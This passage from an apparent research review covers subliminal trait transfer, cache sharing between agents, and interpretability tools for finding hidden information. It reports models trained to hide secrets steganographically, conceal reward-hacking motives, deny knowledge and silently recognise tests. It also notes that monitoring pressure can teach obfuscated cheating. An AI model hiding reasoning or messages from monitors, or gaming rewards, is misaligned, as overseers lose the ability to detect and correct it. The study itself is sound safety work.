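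This account is convincing for traits that consist of a single word, but it may not explain the owl experiment. The link between "seven" and "eight" is obvious, unlike the one between "owl" and "087". When Madl ran a test closer to the original design, with number sequences and a favourite digit, the student's probability of writing the hidden digit averaged only 1.7 per cent. Madl does not claim that entanglement is the main carrier in that setting and says divergence tokens may matter more.

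Madl also tested a more complex behaviour, agreeing with users' false claims. Students acquired 63 per cent of the teacher's tendency to do this when training excluded words of agreement and correction, and 59 per cent when it also excluded related words. The behaviour therefore depended mostly on the network's internal computation rather than on links between words in the output layer.

The single-word trait didn't need a shared starting point. It passed from Pythia to RedPajama-INCITE-3B, a separately trained model that uses the same tokens, about as strongly as to another copy of Pythia. Models trained on similar text apparently learn similar relations between words, and these can carry a trait from one model to the other. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites a study in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts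 covered a broad range of subjects, so using a different base model doesn't rule out hidden transfer.

### Neighbouring traits and images

A student may also acquire a trait that its teacher was never given. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal from lists of 30 and measured how training on their output changed the student's probability of naming each item on the list. A teacher that liked emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of saying "green" by a larger factor than its probability of saying "emerald". In 75 per cent of 900 comparisons, some other item gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 56 per cent a closely related item did. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's own trait could therefore miss other traits it has learned.

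Zhao and Zhong's results also help to choose between the explanations, because steering vectors predicted the transfer better than entangled tokens did in their twelve sets of experiments on Qwen2.5. They compared several ways of predicting which traits would increase. Adding the teacher's vector to the untrained student and seeing which answers became more likely gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the actual transfer. Two measures based on entangled tokens gave correlations of −0.13 to 0.44.

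Amjith and colleagues found that training a model on numbers can change how it represents images. They trained students based on Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and pictures, on number sequences alone. Of the 56 students, 53 came to represent unrelated pictures as slightly more like their teacher's favourite subject. For animals and colours, the representations moved on average about 5 per cent of the way towards pictures of that subject. Adding one constant vector to every token of the original model reproduced and exceeded this shift, as the steering account predicts.

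The researchers then used these students to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the student's teacher favoured cats, the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Colour preferences had almost no effect on the pictures.

Student models often learned the subject without the teacher's attitude to it. When asked in text which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat 42 per cent of the time, and students of cat-hating teachers 39 per cent. Before training, the figure was 8 per cent. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers when the teacher loved it and in 3 per cent when the teacher hated it. Some students that seem to have inherited a preference may only have become more likely to mention the subject.

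### How fragile the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on training with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank determines how complex it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Both effects weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

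The effect also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation, such as "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher gave answers containing "wolf", at rank 8. Before training, the rate was 8.9 per cent.

| Instruction during training | Tested with the Qwen instruction | Tested with an empty instruction | Tested with a ChatGPT instruction |
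|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21% | 13% | 19% |
| Empty | 2% | 20% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 1% | 13% | 98% |

A student could thus mention wolves very often under one instruction and almost never under another. Nief and colleagues traced this to the tokens that training and testing shared. Most of the effect remained for cats and eagles when they applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", but it disappeared when they applied the correction everywhere except that word.

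Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer of preferences in three models when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, preferences did transfer when they used Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's adjustment separately, but not when they used plain gradient descent. They mention that another group found transfer with plain gradient descent, but they could not reproduce that result.

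Changing the data can also remove the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text destroyed the signal in earlier studies. But *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that when the teacher itself did the paraphrasing, transfer was strong for two of five animal preferences, weak for two and absent for one.

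The word "artifact" may still be too strong. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI hasn't published. More serious traits can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired a new ability, a hidden trigger and a tendency to hack in tests of AI agents, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup. Traits can transfer even when the teacher doesn't produce the training data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student trained only on its own answers picked up another model's hidden trait through the scores that model gave those answers. Accidental transfer is therefore possible in several kinds of training, but hard to predict.

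### What this implies about activations

To continue a list of numbers, a teacher model does not need information about its preference for owls. Experiments by Blank and colleagues show that a direction in the teacher's activations carries this information and changes the numbers the teacher writes. This result supports the view that surplus information leaks into outputs. It is stronger causal evidence than the PIN experiments provided, where adding or removing a direction had an average effect close to zero.

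None of the teacher's activations reach the student. The data carries the trait, and the student acquires it only by changing its own weights, typically over about 10,000 examples. Identifying one animal out of 16 takes 4 bits, so each example carries very little information about the trait. These experiments give no evidence that a model could use such numbers to send another model a message during a conversation.

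The love of owls isn't always pure surplus either. Nief and colleagues give an example of instructions that end by telling the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal. This makes the trait relevant to everything the teacher writes, even if a list of numbers offers no obvious way to express it. But such an instruction isn't necessary, because teachers that acquired the trait through fine-tuning also pass it on. Their weights store the trait, and it affects their activations whatever the prompt.

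### Models that exchange activations

When one model sends another a text message, the receiver computes its own activations from the words and doesn't receive the sender's. Some newer systems transfer the sender's KV cache instead. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced LatentMAS, a system in which several copies of one model work on a problem together. Each copy can continue its reasoning by feeding its last activation back in as the next input, without choosing a word. The system then places that copy's cache in front of the next copy's cache at every layer. The receiver can attend to these entries as if it had read the sender's material and done the sender's reasoning itself.

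Different models can't use each other's caches directly, because they represent information differently. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, solved this by training a small network, the fuser, to translate between two models that have read the same question. At each layer,

new cache = receiver's cache + F(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

where F is the fuser. The two models stay unchanged while the fuser learns to improve the receiver's answers. Average accuracy was about 3 to 5 per cent higher than when the models exchanged text, and answers came about 2.5 times faster. A third system, KVComm, transfers the cache from only some layers.

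A cache takes up far more space than a message. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), teams that shared full caches transferred an average of 279 megabytes per problem. They answered 34 per cent of 65 problems exactly right, compared with 23 per cent for teams that exchanged text. As with a single activation, the size of a cache is a poor guide to how much information it holds, or how much of that information the receiver uses.

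### What the receiver uses

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by swapping caches. They showed the sender a list of made-up names and code words, then asked the receiver which of four names went with a given word. With the right cache from LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With the cache from an irrelevant list, it did no better than guessing. When it received the cache from another question, it gave that question's answer about 64 per cent of the time.

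The results were very different on standard tests of maths, science and medicine, which the receiver could attempt alone. Replacing the right cache with one from another problem changed the Qwen3 models' accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points. On the medical questions, filling the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using another problem's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently benefited from having a normal cache in front of its own but made little use of the information in it. Zhang and Emu (2026, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*) likewise conclude that higher accuracy does not show what a latent message contributes.

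If a receiver has its own copy of the problem, a cache from a different problem gives it only surplus information. Such a cache did little damage, which supports the view that surplus information is harmless, at least for these tests. But the same kind of cache misled a receiver that lacked the information it needed. Whether irrelevant activations influence a model may therefore depend on what other information the model has.

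The other systems transferred less in the same test of names and code words. KVComm passed on part of the sender's information, and Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of specific facts with the translator that Fu and colleagues had released.

### What crosses beyond the task

The receiver needed the code words, so they do not show whether unnecessary information also passes between models. Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, came across a clearer case while building software that saves a document's cache for later requests. They computed the cache for a prompt with "My name is" and a surname, followed by a document, but saved only the part that did not contain the name. They then reused it in a new request that asked the model to answer a question about the document and state the user's name. For 35 of 100 surnames, the model gave the right name in at least one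 of three attempts. It never did so when the name was not in the original prompt.

The name was irrelevant to the document, and the new request contained no trace of it. The document's cache entries must have encoded it, much as later summaries encoded a deleted passcode in the experiments by Kontonis and colleagues. Here the model also used the information, but it had to be asked. The original prompt asked the model to repeat the name, which may have made the name more prominent than a passing detail. The sender and receiver were also the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, serving two requests.

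Fu and colleagues found that cache entries can absorb useful information in the same way. They had a model read worked examples and then a question, deleted the cache entries for the examples, and kept those for the question. Accuracy was 62.3 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent without the examples and 63.4 per cent with all the entries kept. Most of the examples' benefit had therefore passed into the question's entries.

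*LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri et al., 2026) measured how much private information an outsider could recover from shared caches by training a decoder to reconstruct each agent's confidential inputs. With Qwen3-4B agents working in sequence, the attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 88 per cent on another. Training the caches to hide this information before they were shared reduced those rates to 22 and 26 per cent, and lowered task scores by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of what the decoder could recover was apparently not needed for the tasks. A receiving agent may use much less of this information than a purpose-built decoder can extract.

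Surplus information can also affect decisions when one model serves people with conflicting interests. In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) had a small model advise two clients in turn while keeping a single cache for both. One client might want cash available at short notice and the other long-term growth. In 22 per cent of 150 decisions, the model departed from the current client's goal, although it had followed that goal when advising the client alone. Setting the cached values for the other client's goal to zero in the middle layers corrected 23 of 166 decisions that had gone against the current client, and spoiled none of the others. The model made similar errors when the researchers recomputed everything from the text of both conversations, so the problem comes from mixing the clients' information rather than from storing it in a cache.

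Sending less of the cache reduces the exposure but may not remove it. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that keeps only 10 to 20 per cent of the positions, and *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) proposes choosing what to send based on what the receiver needs. The second paper warns that even such a message is not guaranteed to be confidential, because the sender computes it from its private context. The surnames in Ikeda and colleagues' study show why leaving out the positions that hold private text may not be enough, since the entries that revealed them belonged to a different part of the text.

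In all these systems, developers decided what to transfer and built the means to do it. The models did not choose to pass on the surplus, unlike the agents that learned to convey a confidential finding past a monitor. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes its channels as the product of supervised training for particular tasks, not as a language that the models developed themselves. The greater change is for supervisors, who may not see everything that is transferred. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that produces text for people to inspect alongside the caches, but the receiver works from the caches, and the text may omit much of what they contain.

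## What interpretability tools can detect

A supervisor with access to a model's activations can examine them as well as the text, using tools that turn activations into something a person can read. These tools differ mainly in how much the supervisor must know beforehand. Training a probe requires a specific property and labelled examples of it. Some methods for uncovering secrets require only a rough idea of what kind of secret the model has. The newest tools describe an activation in plain English, which can reveal subjects the supervisor had not thought of.

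### Reading a known secret

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, used probes to look for secrets in models trained to leak them. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to pass on a four-letter secret from the prompt in ordinary-looking text. Several words would fit at most points in a text, and the models learned to choose among them so that a reader with the right key could recover the secret. The best version conveyed all four letters of new secrets 78 per cent of the time.

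Programs that search for hidden messages usually compare the statistics of a suspicious text with those of normal text. Westphal and colleagues argue that this is a poor test for a fine-tuned model, because any fine-tuning changes how a model writes. They prove that a model can hide a large amount of data while these statistics stay within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

They therefore gave 1,000 different secrets to the fine-tuned models and the original models, and trained probes to read the secrets from the activations at four layers. The original models' activations also carry information about the secret, because it is in the prompt, so a successful probe is not evidence of hiding. The evidence is that the secret becomes easier to read in the layers just before the output. Probes on later layers were up to 33 per cent more accurate in the fine-tuned models than in the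 originals.

One set of probes predicted each hidden bit separately, on the assumption that the investigator had already worked out the code. At the final layer, these probes reached 95 to 100 per cent accuracy on most of the fine-tuned models and about 60 per cent on the original models. The high accuracy is unsurprising because the final layer determines the next word, which carries the bit. An investigator who knew the code could decode the text without probes.

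In a second test, closer to a real investigation, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct a numerical representation of the secret from the activations without using the code. The reconstructions were closer to the true secret in the fine-tuned models, although the difference was less clear for one version of Ministral. For the other models, the difference remained even when the researchers scrambled the hidden message so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. Activations can therefore contain signs of hiding that the output does not. But the investigator still needs prompts with known secrets to train the probe, and a clean copy of the model for comparison.

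Training a model only to hide secrets lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9 to 33 percentage points, which might arouse suspicion. The drop was smaller when ordinary instructions made up a quarter of the training data. The final-layer probes still recovered at least 96 per cent of the hidden bits in 15 of 16 models trained on this mixture.

Logits can also reveal that a text contains a hidden message. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a model that hides random 128-bit messages at about 1.8 bits per token. The paper measures detection by area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen text with a hidden message than to a randomly chosen text without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect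 separation gives 1.

A classifier that used features of the text reached an AUC of 0.62, while one that used the model's full logits reached 1.00. An outside reader would therefore struggle to tell which texts contained messages, but the company running the model could use the logits to separate them. The logit classifier was trained on examples of this method, so it might not recognise others.

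### How much of an activation a property explains

A probe can read a property perfectly even if the property accounts for very little of the activation. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction from an ordinary probe. It predicts the activation from a list of known properties of the input. They score it by the share of the activations' variation that it fails to predict:

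unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total variance

They then remove one property from the list, refit the probe and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose colour, shape and size together leave 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. If the figure rises to 41 per cent without colour and 60 per cent without shape, colour explains 1 percentage point that the other properties don't, and shape explains 20. An ordinary probe might still predict both properties with perfect accuracy.

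Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast in wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each property, ordinary probes identified the speaker 94.5 per cent of the time and the speech sound 70.3 per cent of the time. But removing the speech sounds from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker's identity did, so the higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that the model mostly represents who is speaking.

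Fine-tuning the model to recognise speakers made its top layers represent almost nothing but the speaker's identity. Speech sounds explained a negligible part of the variance in those layers, but an ordinary probe could still identify the sounds better than chance.

The encoding probe also helps separate properties that tend to occur together. In BERT, an older text model, a word's grammatical role is partly predictable from the word itself. Removing grammar from the list of properties raised the unexplained variance even though information about the words remained, so the activations contain grammatical information beyond what the individual words supply. Garg compares probes with the wording alone for a similar purpose.

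The encoding probe's results depend on which properties the researchers include and in how much detail they describe each one. This version also captures only linear relationships. A property that explains a small share of the variance can still affect the model's behavior, since a later layer may respond strongly to a small difference. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe cannot establish that the model uses the information it detects.

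### Guessing a secret of a known kind

Investigators often suspect that a model is withholding something but don't know what it is. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never wrote it. The second followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but refused to reveal what it meant. The third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

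For each secret, the researchers gave a smaller model, the auditor, one exchange and the output of one tool. They told it what kind of secret to look for and asked it to guess the secret. It had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and the researchers scored how close in meaning the best one was.

Some of the tools were black-box methods, which need only the model's input and output. The most successful was prefilling, in which the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model continues a message from the user. For the white-box methods, which used activations, the researchers gave the auditor either the top tokens from the logit lens or the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with a short description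 or a list of related words.

When the investigator asked for the secret directly, both forms of prefilling succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder also improved the auditor's guesses in these two settings, but by less. No method helped much in guessing the secret word. The researchers explain that a model can refuse to answer without accessing its secret, in which case the activations may contain little information about it.

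The white-box tools did better when the models answered ordinary requests. A model that is giving hints about gold has to represent gold, so the logit lens listed related words, including translations of "gold" into other languages. Some of the sparse autoencoder's features concerned the colour yellow and precious materials. Lists of words generally helped the auditor more than descriptions of features. The tools did not help on the original models, except that the original model could already decode some of the hidden instructions.

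The success of prefilling depended heavily on the wording. In a preliminary test of ten openings, success rates for revealing the user's gender ranged from 45 to 88 per cent, but none of the openings revealed the secret word. Prefilling worked much better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. They suggest that training had suppressed the English word rather than the model's knowledge of it.

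Cywiński and colleagues also found that their test design could make white-box tools look more effective than they are. In an earlier version, the small training sets left traces of the secret in the models' activations even when it wasn't relevant, which made the secret word unrealistically easy to find. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Real secrets might be even harder to detect if they emerge gradually over long training.

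### Translating activations into English

All of these methods require the investigator to have some idea of what to look for. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in writing without a question to guide them, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each autoencoder is built from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

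If h is the activation, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, training reduces

loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its text does not change smoothly as its weights change. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours the ones that lead to a closer reconstruction.

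The researchers report how much of the variation between activations survives the round trip:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of |h − average h|²

A reconstructor scores 0 if it always produces the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Their explanations therefore lose 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, which is more than enough to include the kind of small but readable property that Shen and colleagues found in the speech model.

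The loss does not require the explanations to be readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both parts on summaries of text written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point.

The two parts could also develop a private code within readable English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor probably relied mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

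### What the explanations have revealed

In an early success, the explanations helped researchers find out why a version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, a fault that nobody would have trained a probe to find. The explanations showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

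The most widely discussed findings concern whether models recognise tests. Developers use simulated situations to see how a model would behave, and the results mean less if the model recognises the simulation. In one test, the model discovers that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 chose not to. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanations of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

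To measure test awareness more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26 per cent from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In the destructive-behaviour test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was below 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

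Knowing that a bug comes from a well-known benchmark does not help a model fix it, except perhaps by helping it recall a solution. On the programming problems, it is therefore a fairly clear case of surplus information. The measurements do not show whether it changed the model's answers.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure moved as expected. Adding a steering vector for being tested raised the measured rate of awareness in all six tests, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to make them more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in eleven tests. The measure can therefore be used to compare conditions, but a rate of 26 per cent does not mean the model was 26 per cent sure it was being tested, because the figure depends on how many tokens the researchers sample.

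In an auditing experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in the system that scores answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor then had to find the hidden motive that connected the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other interpretability tools.

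This is a clear improvement, but at least 85 per cent of the investigations still failed. The autoencoder gave no benefit when the auditor could search the early training data, where a simple search quickly found the documents behind the behaviour. The layer also mattered, since the output of an autoencoder for a later layer often mentioned the individual habits but not the motive that connected them.

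Explanations can also contain information that a model cannot itself report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. So a capable reader could have inferred the same information from the text, but the explanations made it easier for the smaller model to state.

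### False statements in the explanations

The explanations also contain many false statements. One described a prompt as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the prompt did not contain. Another, about a text on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. An investigator can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but has no equivalent check for false statements about what the model was thinking.

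Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme of a text were more often true than statements about specific details, and that statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. On average, deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this measure was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, so longer training alone does not seem to reduce it.

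Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the errors by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones. When they did this briefly at the end of training, the explanations became substantially more accurate, though less sensitive to concepts they had injected into the activations. Doing it throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the difficulty lies in the training goal. A good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false explanation can contain that information too. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "blue sphere" whenever the image showed a red one, and "red sphere" whenever it showed a blue one. The reconstructor could learn this reversal and recover every activation perfectly, even though every explanation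 gave the wrong colour.

Evidence from a closely related method supports this concern. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that method's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The explanations are still useful, since they led researchers to the faulty translations, which the researchers could confirm independently. An explanation is better evidence when it leads to a testable prediction.

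### From presence to use

Even a true explanation shows only that information is present. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether several activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, could predict how changing the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. The tools did no better than reading the transcript. This matters for hidden influence because an investigator usually wants to know whether the model would have acted differently without the information.

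In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions at the start of the conversation included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took an explanation of the model's activations that referred to the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations made it give odd numbers more often, and worked better than adding a random vector.

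The edited text did not mention which kind of number to write, so the change probably affected how the model represented the reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model used this representation. But the experiment was fragile, because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment, their attempts to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded only about half the time.

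### When a tool finds nothing

A negative result may mean that the investigator looked in the wrong place. In the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than reading the text did. Part of the reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens from a reply thousands of tokens long can easily miss the passage where the suspicion appears. But even the explanations for tokens next to such passages showed no sign of it.

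Bazzani and Mossing also found that detecting secret words depended on where they looked. Their autoencoder was trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but it found six of the words more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. The words also came up far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. A version that received activations from 28 layers at once did better on these words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead had their tool describe the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and those of the original. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested, but the method requires a copy of the original model.

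Training a tool for longer can make it less sensitive to some information. All the abilities that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the tool's explanations became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces such details with others that help more with reconstruction. A private intention that takes up little of the activation could disappear from the explanations in the same way.

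Compute also limits the search, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes need much less compute and can run continuously, but they detect only the properties they were trained to find. This is a serious restriction in subliminal learning, where a student may acquire a trait that nobody thought to test for.

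### Training against the detector

Penalising a model whenever an interpretability tool detects something unwanted may teach the model to hide it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) reports this effect in a model's written reasoning. When researchers at OpenAI penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, it learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. They recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's reasoning.

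The penalty in that case acted on text, but a penalty based on activations could have a similar effect. Training might remove the unwanted information or only move it into a form the tool cannot detect. For example, a linear probe would miss a colour stored in the signs of two numbers. Westphal and colleagues acknowledge that future training methods may be able to hide secrets from linear probes in general.

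In the experiments by Aoki and colleagues, models that only saw a score in their prompt could barely shift their activations to raise it. Training is a much stronger pressure because it changes the weights directly. A developer can keep a detector informative by leaving it out of training and using it only to check the finished model. Even then, rejecting versions until the detector finds nothing would favour models that it misses.

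## What information-bottleneck methods can measure and remove

Developers could train a model to discard whatever information its task doesn't need, instead of searching its activations for unwanted information. The information-bottleneck principle expresses this aim as a quantity to minimise. The principle works well on small examples with one fixed task, but researchers have struggled to measure the quantity in real networks and to decide what a general-purpose model should discard.

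### The objective on four images

As before, X is the input, Y the correct answer and Z the activation. The best activation is the one that minimises

I(Z;X) − b × I(Z;Y)

The first term is a cost for each bit the activation keeps about the input. The second is a reward for each bit it keeps about the answer, and b sets the size of the reward. For the four equally likely images and the question "Is it a sphere?", the totals are:

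| What the activation keeps | Bits about the image | Bits about the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 2 | 1 | 2 − b |
| Shape only | 1 | 1 | 1 − b |
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the shape always beats keeping everything, because dropping the colour saves a bit and loses nothing about the answer. It also beats keeping nothing whenever b is greater than 1. Since I(Z;X) equals I(Z;Y) plus the surplus, the objective can also be written as

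surplus − (b − 1) × I(Z;Y)

so for any b above 1 it penalises surplus and rewards information about the answer.

An activation that holds only the shape is useless if the next question is about colour. For the activation to serve both questions, Y would have to include both answers, which together identify the image. Keeping everything would then give 2 − 2b, the lowest total for any b above 1, so no information would count as surplus. A general-purpose model therefore has no single target to compress towards.

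Changing b does not help much either, because developers can't use it to choose a moderate amount of compression. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that when the input fully determines the answer, as it does here, the same solution is best for every b above 1. At exactly 1, many solutions tie, including pointless ones such as recording the shape for a random half of the images and nothing for the rest. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a different objective that does allow moderate compression.

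### Whether ordinary training compresses

Developers would not need a special method if ordinary training removed surplus information. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) argued in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that networks must compress their input to do well on new examples. They relied on a bound on the gap between the information measured in n training examples and its true value. The bound is proportional to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power of I(Z;X), so each extra bit that the representation Z keeps about the input X doubles it. But this is a worst-case bound, so a network that keeps more information may still do well.

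In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported such compression. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes and estimated the information in each layer during training. For these estimates, they divided each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as identical. Information about both the input and the answer rose at first. Once the networks made few errors, information about the input slowly fell for the rest of training. The researchers attributed this fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random samples of the data.

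Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced the fall in estimated information about the input but traced it to the type of neuron. The original networks used the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grow, most values move close to these limits and fall into the two outermost bins, so each neuron provides only about one bit. With ReLU, a more widely used function with no upper limit, the estimated information kept rising. Tanh networks also compressed when trained without random sampling. Some networks did well on new data without compressing, and others compressed but did worse.

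In their last experiment, Saxe and colleagues trained a simple network with 100 inputs, 70 of which had no bearing on the answer. Information about those 70 rose briefly and then fell, even though total information about the input showed no such fall. Training can therefore reduce irrelevant information without any visible compression overall. However, those 70 inputs were irrelevant in every example. A language model needs an object's colour for some questions but not others, so its training gives it no consistent reason to discard colour.

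### Why exact measurements reveal so little

The bins mattered because the exact amount of information hardly ever changes. If a neuron has the value 0.500 for a red sphere and 0.501 for a blue one, an exact measure counts the full bit of colour information because the values differ. With bins 0.1 wide, both values fall into the same bin and the estimate is zero.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that when a network has no random noise and uses neurons such as tanh, the exact information its activations carry about the input is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite set of inputs. For the 4,096 patterns, it is 12 bits at practically every stage of training, and the binned estimates approached 12 bits as the bins got smaller. The researchers concluded that the earlier studies had measured clustering,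 or how closely training had packed together the activations for inputs with the same answer.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, with probability one, a standard transformer language model produces different last-token activations for any two different prompts. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the model's weights. Because every step in the model is smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly small set of them. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is positive. Random starting weights have zero probability of being in the small set, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The researchers also compared about 5 billion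 pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same activation.

Nikolaou and colleagues used this property to recover prompts. Given the activations at every position in one layer, their program tries different first tokens until one reproduces the first activation, then does the same for each later token. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. The researchers point out that anyone who stores or transmits such activations is in effect handling the user's text. This matters for the systems that pass caches between models.

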